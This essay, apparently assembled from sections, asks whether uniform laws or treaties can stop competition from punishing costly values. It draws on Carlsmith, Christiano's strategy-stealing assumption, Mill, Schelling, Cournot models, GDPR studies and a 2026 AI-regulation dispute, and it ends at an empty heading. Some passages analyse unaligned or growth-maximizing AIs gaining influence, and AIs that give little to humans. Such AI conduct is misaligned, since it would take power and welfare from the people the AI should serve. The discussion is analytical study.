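# Can uniform binding rules remove the competitive cost of costly values?

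## Costly values and the idea of binding every competitor

A uniform binding rule is a law, treaty or enforced norm that puts the same requirement on every competitor in a field. One common argument for such rules is that they protect competitors who act on costly values. A factory owner who refuses to employ children pays more for labour than a rival who employs them, and if the rival spends the difference on new machines, the first owner may eventually lose the market. On this argument, a law against child labour lets the first owner keep refusing to employ children without losing the market.

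The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the argument to advanced AI in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He expects that once machines can do any job, human labour will be hopelessly uncompetitive in almost every line of work. He doesn't think this alone dooms human values, because one party's values can direct another's labour. In his example, parents hire a security guard to watch over their children. The guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value. If a very capable AI took the guard's place, people who can no longer earn anything by their own work might still have formidable labour acting for them. The problem arises when many people, firms and states each own such an AI, want different things, and compete.

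### Faithful AIs, rival owners

Most research on making AI safe aims at what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls intent alignment. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he defined it as the property that an AI is trying to do what its user wants. His earlier essay, *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), compares such a system to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. If the assistant mistakenly thinks its employer prefers apples to oranges and buys apples, Christiano still counts it as aligned, because his definition concerns the assistant's motives, not its knowledge or skill.

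The definition also doesn't require the employer to want anything good. Christiano says explicitly that he means getting an AI to try to do the right thing, and that working out which thing is right is a separate problem. So an AI that faithfully runs a hospice and one that faithfully runs a protection racket are equally aligned in this sense. If every AI were aligned this way, none would turn on its employer, but the employers would still compete with one another, and some would care far more than others about gaining ground.

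*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that leaders will want AI that serves their own interests, so the most powerful systems will probably come from states trying to expand their influence. It concludes that states that do not put power first are likely to lose influence to states that do, perhaps with catastrophic results, even if the AI is aligned. But a state with gentle aims has the same reason as any other to gather power first and decide how to use it later, and it is not clear why it would be any worse at gathering it.

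### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano gave that reply a precise form in 2019. In his example, humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI (one with aims that humans don't share) controls 1%. One might hope that humans end up with at least 99% of the influence over the long-run future. The argument for this, which Christiano credits to the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, relies on symmetry. If the humans are split into 99 groups with 1% of the resources each, and each group is as good at acquiring influence as the AI, then each should end up with about as much influence as the AI, and together they should keep about 99%.

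The argument depends most on the claim that each group is as good at gaining influence as the others. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain long-run influence, a similar-sized group of humans could do something analogous and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that the humans can choose later what to do with it, since they don't yet know what they will want. The word "stealing" comes from game theory and misleads some readers. The humans don't have to take anything from the AI or watch it and copy its moves, and copying would often come too late. They only need an AI of their own that is as good at finding plans.

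Carlsmith illustrates the assumption with a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competing against a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both fight, trade and accumulate in the same way. They differ only at the end, when the machine builds paperclips and the utilitarian builds something happy.

The same reasoning applies to rival owners whose AIs are all faithful. A human-centered owner is a person or group whose AI serves human welfare and respects moral limits as well as pursuing growth. If the assumption held without exception, this owner would grow as fast as any rival of equal size, however ruthless, and there would be no competitive disadvantage for a binding rule to remove.

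Christiano concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't really true but is close enough to the truth to work with. He listed eleven ways it could fail and considered the difficulty of aligning AI the most important. The last item on his list, that people care about things besides their influence over the distant future, bears most directly on costly values. If an AI with 1% of resources spends everything on gaining influence while humans spend only a tenth of theirs on it, he would not be surprised to see the AI end up with around 10% of the influence. (One part against 9.9 gives about 9%.) He regards this as a one-time loss, which a human majority might even recover, for instance by taxing those who save.

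### The values tax

The symmetry argument holds only if both sides are willing to use the same means and reinvest the same share of what they gain. Values can break either condition. A growth maximizer is a competitor that accepts no limit on gaining resources and wants them only in order to gain more. The *values tax* is the growth or resources an owner gives up by acting on values that a growth maximizer ignores.

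Some values put their holders at a competitive disadvantage because they forbid certain means whatever the gain. Philosophers call these side constraints. A used-car dealer who will not lie about a worn gearbox loses sales to one who will. She can't solve this by lying now and giving the profits to charity later, because her value forbids the lie itself. Carlsmith similarly argues that the paperclip maximizer may be willing to lie, cheat and steal while good agents are not. He adds that the most competitive way to run an economy or a state might involve exploitation or tyranny. He also remarks that the strategy-stealing assumption came out of a broadly consequentialist tradition, one that judges acts by their results. To someone who thinks that way, doing whatever wins and putting the winnings to good use looks like an available plan, but side constraints often rule it out.

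A side constraint does not always have a net cost, though. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) considers AI agents that are "moral" in the narrow sense that they cannot cheat the other party. It raises the worry that competition will gradually eliminate such agents, but finds that this follows less immediately when two parties have to decide whether to trust each other. An agent that visibly cannot cheat works like a bond or money in escrow, since its user no longer has to persuade anyone that she will cooperate. The honest dealer may likewise win back customers who have heard that she never lies. Her values tax is the sales she loses minus the sales that trust brings in, and in some trades it could be zero or even negative if customers can tell that she is honest.

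Other values put people at a competitive disadvantage because serving them uses up resources that could have gone into growth. These consumption values include leisure, art and care for the old. Suppose a baker closes for ten weeks every summer to be with her children, giving up about a fifth of the year's profit, while her rival across the road stays open. They start with equal capital, each would make 10% a year on it by staying open all year, and both reinvest all their profit. The rival's capital then grows by 10% a year and hers by 8%. She becomes far richer over time, but her share of their combined capital falls to about 29% after fifty years and about 14% after a hundred.

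Christiano's picture of a one-time loss seems too optimistic for values like leisure and care. It fits someone who sets aside one lump sum for present enjoyment and lets the rest grow untouched, but most people keep spending a share of each year's income on these values.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model of AIs that grow in proportion to the resources they keep, so giving to humans slows them down. If even one AI with some resources cares little enough about human welfare, the share going to humans falls to a correspondingly low level in finite time. The AIs that do care also have a reason to hold back, because a gift from one benefits all of them and each would rather another gave. The AIs in the model act on their own values. If they instead acted faithfully on their owners' values, the pressure should be much the same,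 because it comes from the growth rates, whoever's values set them.

### A different cost: making the AI aligned at all

The values tax is easy to confuse with what people who work on AI safety call the "alignment tax". They usually mean the disadvantage an owner accepts to have an AI that does what the owner wants. In *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, his notes on a gathering where Carlsmith gave a shorter version of the talk, Rylan Schaeffer (2025) writes that developing and deploying such an AI may be slower and cost more. Carlsmith distinguishes this from a tax that comes from the content of the values themselves, and gives moral constraints as his example.

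The cost of alignment and the values tax can occur separately. An owner who wants only growth still has to make sure that the AI pursues that goal and not some aim it picked up in training, so this owner bears the cost of alignment but no values tax. An owner with many scruples whose engineers had solved alignment fully and at no cost would still bear the whole values tax. Better engineering can shrink the cost of alignment towards zero, but it doesn't reduce the values tax, because an honest car dealer's perfectly obedient AI will also decline to lie about the gearbox, even if that loses the sale.

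Carlsmith mentions that goodness may be harder to aim an AI at than something countable, such as clicks on a web page. If so, alignment costs more for owners with subtle values than for owners with crude ones, which blurs the line between the alignment tax and the tax from values. He still counts this extra cost as part of alignment, which seems right, since a better training method would remove it. He thinks the separate tax from values is the cleanest way to express a common intuition that something frightening would remain even after researchers had solved alignment.

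### The growth maximizer

Measuring a values tax requires a competitor who is free of it. A paperclip maximizer is not entirely free of it, because it ultimately wants paperclips and must leave enough raw material to make them. Carlsmith therefore describes "locust-like" value systems, whose holders want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose an agent reaching a new galaxy could burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. A paperclip maximizer would think this crazy, because it would be destroying its future paperclips, but a locust would do it. Others could not bargain with the locust to avoid this waste, because the waste is what it wants.

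Whether this kind of waste would increase speed depends on the physics of space travel, on which Carlsmith claims no expertise. He reports that some people he talks to are confident that defenders would have the advantage in space. The galaxy example illustrates what a value system with no other aims would be willing to do, but it isn't evidence that one will appear. He also warns against picturing a mindless competitor. An agent that outcompetes everyone across space has to build spaceships and solve new problems, so it would probably have to be extremely intelligent.

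During the talk, Carlsmith called his own term "locusts" a "biasing label". When an audience member used it in the discussion afterwards, he said he was regretting it and suggested "power maximizer", or anything else that didn't imply a pest. "Growth maximizer" is similarly neutral, which helps when the competitor might be an ordinary investment fund.

Carlsmith also made a more substantive concession, admitting that it is "a little cheat-sy" to show that good values could lose by picking their opponent from every possible value system. Actual rivals have scruples and indulgences of their own. When the same audience member pointed out that no full-blown locusts exist today and that the early ones would be half-locusts at most, Carlsmith answered that there is still pressure in that direction, because wanting power for its own sake tends to help in getting it. The pure growth maximizer is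 best treated as the far end of a scale. Against a real competitor somewhere along that scale, an owner loses only the difference between their two values taxes, so two bakers who both close for the summer lose nothing to each other.

### Making everyone pay

The proposal is to bind every competitor to the same rule. If the baker's difficulty is that her rival stays open, a law could close every bakery for the same ten weeks. If the dealer's difficulty is that other dealers lie, a law could make all of them disclose faults, with fines heavy enough that they comply. Carlsmith's own answer to growth maximizers is similarly to forbid the creation of agents with such values, or to limit expansion, reproduction or the build-up of arms for everyone, though he finds the power this would take frightening. For owners of AI, a law, treaty or enforced norm would set the same limits on what all their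 AIs may do, and perhaps oblige them all to spend the same share of income on human welfare. Everyone would grow somewhat more slowly, including growth maximizers against their wishes, so human-centered owners would not fall behind by acting on their values.

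## The argument that a cost shared by all gives no one an edge

The case for binding every competitor is a chain of claims, and it fails if any one of them does:

1. Over the long run, an owner's influence depends on how fast its resources grow compared with those of its rivals.
2. The values tax shows up as a lasting gap between growth rates.
3. A rule that puts the cost on every competitor closes that gap.
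4. The competitors, or someone with power over them, can adopt such a rule.
5. The rule can cover every competitor whose growth matters.
6. Someone can enforce it, so that it really slows those who would rather ignore it.
7. It can last as long as the competition does.

The remaining sections examine these claims in order, starting with whether the same rule slows everyone by the same amount. If it does, the third claim follows by algebra.

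The claim that influence depends on relative growth is more doubtful than it looks. Carlsmith says he is mainly interested in competition where each gain in power makes the next one easier. In such competition, an owner's share of all resources is a fair measure of its influence over things that owners fight or bid over, such as land or elections, but a poor measure of what it can do on its own. A hospital whose budget has grown fiftyfold can treat far more patients, however rich other owners have become.

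Relative growth also matters less if small owners can defend what they have. One reader who replied to Carlsmith's talk thought it perhaps 80% likely that space warfare favours defenders, and concluded that leaving locust-like competitors unrestrained would lose only about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The figure is one person's guess, but it seems right that the safer a small holding is, the less its owner needs a rule that slows everyone else.

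### The arithmetic of growth and shares

Let $A$ be the resources of the human-centered owner and $B$ those of her rival, and let them grow at rates $a$ and $b$. Her share of the total is $A/(A+B)$, which depends only on the ratio of $A$ to $B$. The logarithm of that ratio changes at a simple rate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{A}{B} = a - b$$

If both grow at the same rate, the right-hand side is zero and her share stays the same. If she grows 2 percentage points more slowly, the log ratio falls by 0.02 every year that the difference lasts. Subtracting the same amount $c$ from both growth rates leaves their difference unchanged, because $(a-c)-(b-c) = a-b$, so a cost that slows both owners equally has no effect on their shares.

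The result extends to any number of competitors through the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how the mix of types in a population changes. If competitor $i$ holds a share $x_i$ and grows at rate $f_i$, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

where $\bar f$ is the average growth rate, weighted by shares. A competitor's share rises if it grows faster than average and falls if it grows more slowly. Adding or subtracting the same amount from every $f_i$ moves the average by that amount too, so each difference $f_i - \bar f$ stays the same.

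This holds even if growth rates depend on who else is competing. Carlsmith doubts that competitors form a single ranking, because A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. In his example, a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. The size of the values tax then depends on which rivals a competitor faces, but a cost that is equal for everyone still drops out of the equation.

The algebra also shows that a uniform rule can leave a competitive disadvantage unchanged. Suppose the honest car dealer grows at 8% a year and her lying rival at 10%. If a new licence fee cuts both rates by 2 points, to 6% and 8%, she loses ground as fast as before. A ban on lying would slow only her rival, since she is already honest, and both would grow at 8%. To close the gap, a rule has to impose on rivals the particular cost that the human-centered owner has already accepted. If a general restriction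 instead halved both growth rates, to 4% and 5%, she would still lose ground, but half as fast.

### Two owners over fifty years

Suppose a human-centered owner and a growth maximizer start with equal resources. Either could grow at 10% a year, compounding continuously, but her values tax is 2 points, so she grows at 8%. After fifty years the log of the ratio between them has fallen to −1. She has about 37% as much as her rival, which gives her about 27% of their combined resources. (The baker who closed for the summer kept 29% over the same period because her profits compounded only once a year.)

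The table gives each owner's resources after fifty years as a multiple of what they started with.

| Case | Human-centered owner | Growth maximizer | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither bears the values tax | 148 | 148 | 50% |
| Only she bears it | 55 | 148 | 27% |
| A rule binds both from year 25 | 55 | 90 | 38% |
| A rule binds both from the start | 55 | 55 | 50% |

If she acts on her values, she ends with 55 with or without the rule. The rule protects her share only by slowing her rival. Anyone who thinks an owner's influence depends on what the owner has, and not on what others have, should therefore conclude that the rule does not benefit her as a protection against competition.

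If the rule takes effect in year 25, her share stays at about 38%. Both owners grow at the same rate from then on, so she doesn't regain what she lost. To return to half, she would need her rival to grow 2 percentage points more slowly than she does for another 25 years. A rule that slowed only the growth maximizer could do that, but it wouldn't be uniform.

Her share at any date depends on the total growth gap that has built up by then. Two other imperfect rules would also leave her with 38% in year 50. One binds both owners from the start but lapses after twenty-five years. The other lasts throughout, but its enforcers are lax, so it costs the growth maximizer only 1 point of growth instead of 2. After a hundred years, her share is still 38% under the rule that came late and lasted, but 27% under the lax rule and 18% under the one that lapsed. Over long periods, then, a late rule does less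 damage to the argument than a lax or temporary one. The damage from a late start stops growing once the rule takes effect, while any growth gap that stays open, however small, eventually takes her share towards zero.

A one-time cost, like the loss Christiano expected in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), has the same effect as the late start. It lowers the log ratio once and has no further effect, so an owner might reasonably accept it and do without a rule.

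### What a perfect rule leaves in place

If every competitor obeyed the rule, and it slowed them all equally and never lapsed, it would remove the relative cost of a costly value, which is the part that its holder bears and her rivals do not. The absolute cost, which is what the constraint costs each competitor whether or not the others bear it too, would remain. In the fifty-year example, the relative cost falls from 2 points of growth to zero, but the absolute cost stays at 2 points and leaves each owner with 63% less than they could have had.

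Whether that is a bad outcome depends on what people got in exchange for the lost growth. The baker who wanted to spend her summers with her children can do so, but her rival, whom the law closes for the same ten weeks, may have wanted only to open a second shop. People outside the competition might also have gained from faster growth, for example through earlier medicines. And if a society uses the owners' resources to protect itself from pandemics or droughts, which the rule doesn't slow, its absolute growth matters even when nobody's share has changed.

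A perfect rule about one value also leaves every other difference between the competitors in place. The most important is probably how much they save. An owner's growth rate is roughly the return on her capital multiplied by the share of that return she reinvests. Suppose a law forbids a profitable but cruel practice, both owners obey it, and both now earn 8%. The growth maximizer reinvests everything, while the human-centered owner spends a tenth of her income on caring for the old, so her capital grows at 7.2%. Her share of their combined capital falls from half to about 40% after fifty years and 31% after a hundred.

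Lawmakers could add a second rule requiring everyone to spend a tenth of their income on care, and then a third for whatever difference shows up next. Or they could cap growth directly, which is close to the limits on expansion that Carlsmith considers. With a cap of 7%, both owners in this example would grow at 7%, and she could spend an eighth of her income however she liked without falling behind. One cap could replace many rules because it applies regardless of how competitors grow or what they do with the rest of their money. But it has to be low enough for the owner with the costliest values to reach it, so the more values it is meant to protect, the greater the absolute cost to everyone.

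Skill and luck would also still matter. Suppose both owners have the same average growth rate, but each one's rate varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 10 points. After fifty years, an owner who started with half would have about a one-in-three chance of holding less than 27% or more than 73%, so luck can move shares as far as the values tax did over that period. A uniform rule removes only the steady disadvantage. Over long periods that disadvantage does more damage than luck because it always pushes the same way. In this example its effect grows in proportion to time, while the typical effect of luck grows with the square root of time.

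### Earlier forms of the argument

John Stuart Mill made this argument about the length of the working day in *Principles of Political Economy with some of their Applications to Social Philosophy* (first published in 1848). Suppose that factory workers would earn nearly the same wages for nine hours as for ten, and that all of them would prefer the shorter day. Mill argued that a worker who refused the tenth hour while others worked it would either find no employer or lose a tenth of his wages. Even a worker who was sure that shorter hours were good for his class could not safely be the first to refuse.

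Mill thought a voluntary agreement to work shorter hours would not be enough, because it becomes more tempting to break as more people keep it. If nearly everyone stops at nine hours, wages adjust so that nine hours earn what ten used to, and anyone who works a tenth hour earns an extra hour's pay on top. Mill saw no harm in a few people doing this, but he thought so many probably would that the rest would have to follow, until everyone was working ten hours for the old wages. A law would make the agreement binding by penalizing anyone who broke it.

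Mill's main contribution is to explain why such a law need not be paternalistic. Critics of state interference argued that individuals are the best judges of their own interest. Mill answered that in cases like this the law carries out the workers' own judgment, which they cannot act on separately. He extended the reasoning to robbery and fraud, where everyone is better off if nobody cheats, but it isn't in anyone's interest to be the only person who refrains. The honest car dealer faces a very similar problem, and most countries have long accepted the uniform rule in her case.

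He was careful about how far the argument went. He said he would not recommend a nine-hour law in the circumstances of his time. He also set aside whether shorter hours would drive a trade's goods out of some of their markets, which he treated as a question of fact for each trade. This is a large omission, since it concerns competition from rivals whom the law doesn't cover.

In Mill's example workers want the rule, but fifteen years later some employers asked for one. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx quotes a petition from early 1863 in which 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, among them Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked for "some legislative enactment" to limit the work of children. They said they deplored the evils of the existing system but could not prevent them "by any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers". Lord Shaftesbury, a campaigner for factory reform, told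 the House of Lords that July that about 11,000 people between six and eighteen worked in the Staffordshire potteries. They usually worked from 6:30 a.m. to 6:30 p.m., and sometimes until eight or nine. An inspector had found young children working in drying rooms where a doctor measured temperatures of 120 to 148 degrees Fahrenheit.

Marx used the petition to illustrate his argument that competition forces the same conduct on all employers, so whether they wreck their workers' health does not depend on the good or ill will of any one of them. The petition is decent evidence for this, because the petitioners were admitting to something discreditable, but it isn't conclusive. According to a local history page, *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry in 1840*, the official inquiry of 1863 counted 180 earthenware and china factories in North Staffordshire, so the 26 firms may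 have been a small minority by number, though they presumably accounted for a larger share of output. Big firms may also have hoped that a law would hurt their smaller rivals more than themselves. Parliament brought the potteries under the Factory Acts in 1864.

In a note added to a later edition, Marx describes employers who did manage to agree among themselves. When cotton became expensive, the mill owners of Blackburn agreed to run shorter hours for a fixed period, which ended in November 1871. The richer owners, who both spun and wove, used the cut in production to expand their businesses at the expense of the small ones. The small owners then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign. All the owners had accepted the same restriction, but it burdened some more than others, and those who lost by it wanted a different rule with the force of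 law.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), which the victors of the First World War created in 1919 to set labour standards, applied the argument to whole countries. The preamble to the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* states that "the failure of any nation to adopt humane conditions of labour is an obstacle" to other nations that want to improve theirs. The text began as Part XIII of the Treaty of Versailles, and its drafters linked labour standards to peace, which they thought could last only if it rested on social justice (Oxford Public International Law, 2015).

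Unlike the Staffordshire potteries, countries have no parliament above them. The ILO's members write common standards, but each state decides whether to ratify them and can leave the organisation. The preamble's claim is also weaker than Mill's, because an obstacle makes improvement harder but not impossible, and some countries did move first. In the same speech of 1863, Shaftesbury said that Britain had passed factory laws before other countries, and that twelve had since followed and gone further. Britain could evidently bear the cost of going first, perhaps because it was far ahead in industry. It is hard to tell from such a history whether foreign competition was preventing reform or was only an excuse for delay.

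The economist Thomas Schelling gave the argument a more general form in a 1973 paper, *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. He began with a 1969 magazine report. Few professional ice hockey players wore helmets at the time, although one had just suffered a serious head injury. Some thought a helmet would make them play worse or look ridiculous. One player admitted that going without was foolish, but said he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league forced everyone to wear helmets.

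The argument is strongest in hockey because players compete only for position. If helmets narrowed every player's vision by the same amount, teams would win and lose about as often as before, so removing the relative cost would leave almost no absolute cost. Growth is different, because an economy that grows more slowly ends up with less. The player's prediction was also slightly optimistic, since the National Hockey League exempted players who had already signed professional contracts when it made helmets compulsory in 1979, and some played without them for years.

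Schelling also made precise Mill's observation that a rule may not need to bind everyone. He defined *k* as the size of the smallest group whose members gain by holding back together even if nobody else joins them. For shorter hours in a trade, *k* might be well below the size of the whole workforce. But when outsiders reinvest their advantage, a group that does well today can still lose in the end. A growth maximizer that starts with 1% of all resources and grows 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else would own half of everything after about 230 years.

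In all these cases, at least some of the competitors wanted the outcome the rule would bring. Mill assumed that the workers wanted shorter hours, the potters asked for a law, and the ILO's founders wrote of nations that "desire to improve". Carlsmith calls this a negative-sum dynamic, in which competition leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. His usual example is an arms race, where everyone has a reason to agree to stop, even if agreement is hard to reach. He thinks people too often confuse this with competition against someone who simply has different values. A hockey player who wears a helmet under a league rule protects his head and keeps his place in the game. But a growth maximizer that accepts the rule in the fifty-year example ends up with 55 instead of 148, and it gets nothing it values in exchange unless the rule also saves it from something worse.

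## When the same rule costs some competitors more than others

In the fifty-year example, the rule worked because it slowed the growth maximizer by exactly 2 points, as much as the human-centered owner's values slowed her. Lawmakers can't directly legislate an equal slowdown, because how much a rule slows each competitor depends on that competitor's business.

Suppose a law limits every delivery van to 50 miles an hour. It costs nothing to a firm whose vans never leave a crowded city, but a firm that carries parcels between cities loses part of each working day. A £1 duty on every parcel would cost both firms the same per parcel. But if they couldn't raise their prices, a firm that makes £5 profit on each parcel would lose a fifth of its profit, and one that makes £1.50 would lose two-thirds. If both buy new vans out of profits, the second firm's growth would fall much further. A rule imposes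 an equal burden only if it slows both firms' growth by the same amount.

### A duty that widens the leader's lead

A model that the French economist Augustin Cournot published in 1838 shows how far equal cost can be from equal burden. Firms sell identical goods, each chooses how much to produce given what the others produce, and total output determines the price. Let the price be 100 minus total output, and let two firms have unit costs $c_1$ and $c_2$. The first firm's profit is $q_1(100 - q_1 - q_2 - c_1)$, which is highest when $q_1 = (100 - c_1 - q_2)/2$. The second firm's best choice has the same form, and solving the two equations together gives

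$$q_1 = \frac{100 - 2c_1 + c_2}{3}$$

with a profit of $q_1^2$. Suppose that the leader's unit cost is 10 and the follower's is 40. The table shows what happens when a rule adds to those costs.

| Added cost per unit | Outputs | Shares | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 and 10 | 80% and 20% | 1,600 and 100 |
| 15 for both | 35 and 5 | 87.5% and 12.5% | 1,225 and 25 |
| 15 for the leader, 10 for the follower | 33.3 and 8.3 | 80% and 20% | 1,111 and 69 |
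| 30 for the leader, none for the follower | 20 and 20 | 50% and 50% | 400 and 400 |

Adding the same cost per unit to both firms widens the leader's relative lead. When both firms pay 15 more per unit, the price rises by only 10, so each absorbs the other 5. The leader was earning 40 on each unit and loses an eighth of its margin, while the follower was earning 10 and loses half.

The effect on growth is even larger. Suppose the leader has capital of 16,000 and the follower 1,000, and both reinvest all their profit. Before the rule, both grow at 10% a year. In the first year after it, the leader grows at 7.7% and the follower at 2.5%, even though the rule's text and unit cost are the same for both.

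To keep both the shares and the growth rates equal, the rule would have to charge the follower 10 for every 15 it charges the leader. Both would then grow at 6.9%. But lawmakers would need to know each firm's costs, and they would be rewarding the follower for being less efficient.

Whether any of this hurts the human-centered owner depends on which firm is hers and why the costs differ. If the leader's costs are lower only because it employs children, a ban on child labour might add 30 to its costs and nothing to hers, leaving the two firms equal, as in the last row. If the ban works that well, it removes her disadvantage, which is the purpose of binding everyone. A general duty unrelated to her values will often increase her disadvantage. Her values tax adds to her costs, so she will often have the thinner margin, and the duty will then take a larger share of her profit than of her rival's.

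### Costs that do not grow with size

Much of the cost of obeying a law hardly depends on how much a firm produces. A company needs roughly the same lawyers, auditors and written procedures whether it has a thousand customers or a million. If a rule costs each firm in the Cournot example a flat 60, neither changes its output, but the leader's profit falls from 1,600 to 1,540 and the follower's from 100 to 40. If the flat cost is 101, the follower would do better to close. The leader would then have the market to itself, produce 45 units and earn 2,025, or 1,924 after paying for compliance, which is 324 more than it earned before the rule.

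The same distinction matters for companies that build products on another company's AI model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies a version of Cournot's model to these companies. Fees that rise with use make each firm produce less, while flat subscription fees don't affect its output. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety makes companies spend more on it, but a strict minimum also cuts their profits and might drive the model's provider out of the market. The analysis covers ordinary failures, such as bad advice to a customer, but not catastrophic risks.

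The best-known evidence on compliance and market share comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which applies largely the same text to a tiny start-up and to Google. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used, for example to place advertisements or count visitors, when enforcement began in May 2018. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of vendors for EU residents fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%. For comparison, when both firms in the Cournot example pay the duty of 15, the usual index of concentration, the sum of squared market shares, rises by about 15%.

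The increase came mainly from vendors that use personal data, and from the growing relative shares of companies owned by Google and Facebook. Here the websites themselves favored large vendors, perhaps because they thought these were less likely to get them into legal trouble. So a small vendor could lose customers even if it complied fully and at little cost.

Both the fall in vendor use and the rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, except among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. Small vendors may have learned to comply, or websites may have stopped worrying about enforcement. This study is good evidence that a uniform rule can quickly give large firms an advantage, but weak evidence that the advantage lasts.

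Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente's *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2024) uses company accounts to compare companies that were more and less exposed to the GDPR through sales to European consumers. It estimates that exposure cut profits by about 8% and sales by about 2%. Large technology companies were relatively unaffected, while small ones lost almost twice the average share of their profits. If profits pay for growth, this is fairly direct evidence that a nearly uniform law burdened competitors unequally.

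### Raising rivals' costs

A competitor that bears less of a rule's cost than its rivals may want the rule for that reason alone. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the general strategy of raising competitors' costs in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm using this strategy gains as soon as a rival cuts output and the price rises, even if the rival stays in the market, whereas a firm that sells below cost to ruin a rival loses money immediately and can only hope to recover it later. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable even if the firm's own costs also rise, provided the price rises by more than its average cost.

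In the Cournot example, a rule that adds $t$ to the leader's unit cost and $s$ to the follower's changes the leader's output by $(s - 2t)/3$. The leader therefore gains whenever the rule raises the follower's unit cost by more than twice as much as its own. If the rule adds 5 to the leader's unit cost and 15 to the follower's, the leader's profit rises from 1,600 to 1,736 and the follower's output falls almost to zero.

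In 1968 the economist Oliver Williamson analysed an example from an American court case in which large coal companies were accused of agreeing with the miners' union to impose the same high wage on every mine. The large mines were heavily mechanized, while the small ones used more labour for each ton of coal, so the same wage raised the small mines' costs more. The agreement would still have looked like a uniform rule that protected workers, and it might have protected them as well.

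### The dispute over "moat-digging"

Some of the largest AI companies faced a similar accusation in 2026. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law modelled on aviation safety. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted outside experts to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the government to be able to block the release of models with unacceptable risks. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. In September, Amodei also proposed that the leading companies slow down together, with a narrow waiver of US antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding.

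Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, responded within days. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports his view that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want barriers to protect them from challengers. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning an effort to keep newcomers from taking an established firm's customers. A month earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. That belief gives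 him reason to be wary of rules that might raise the cost again.

Some smaller rivals agreed with him. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, described the pacing plan as the latest of several attempts by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape the rules. Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argued that Amodei had asked for audits rather than product liability because audits are a fixed cost that a large company absorbs easily, while liability grows with what a product does.

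The column offers no data, but the Cournot example supports this part of its reasoning. A liability charge of 15 a unit reduces the follower's profit by 75 and the leader's by 375, while a flat audit fee of 75 reduces each firm's profit by 75. A leader that expected one or the other would therefore prefer the audit. But the example doesn't support treating liability as the neutral choice, because the per-unit charge also increases the leader's market share.

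Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He pointed to SB 53, a Californian transparency law that Anthropic supported and that, by his account, exempts companies below $500 million. He added that the federal testing he favours would be stricter for the most advanced models, and that he wanted pacing to hold back the best models while leaving others free to catch up. In January, before the dispute, a commentary in Lawfare had already noted how often he asked lawmakers to spare companies that were not working at the frontier.

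If the laws work as he describes, the basic accusation is wrong about the smallest firms. Suppose a rule costs the leader 5 a unit and exempts the follower. The follower's output rises from 10 to 11.7, and the leader's falls. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* claims that under an approval process "keyed to model size", Anthropic would clear the threshold and start-ups would not. But under the June proposal, a start-up whose model is below the threshold has no test to pass.

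The accusation is stronger for firms close to the frontier. A challenger that grows past the threshold must cover the fixed costs from less revenue than the leaders have. Under a pacing rule, it could also catch up with the leaders but could not overtake them without being slowed itself. But a firm that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford its auditors, so the fixed costs alone are unlikely to protect the leaders much.

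The terms of the June proposal may matter more than its cost. Amodei wants the authorities to be able to reverse a release as well as block one. A company that runs its model only on its own computers can withdraw it, but one that publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) cannot recall the copies. The same rule would therefore burden developers of open models much more. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* names Meta, which publishes such models, as the competitor most exposed. Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, so the cost of audits does not explain its exposure.

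None of this establishes the companies' motives, which are as hard to determine as those of the Staffordshire potteries that asked for a law. The distribution of costs is easier to check. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

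### Competition on whatever the rule leaves open

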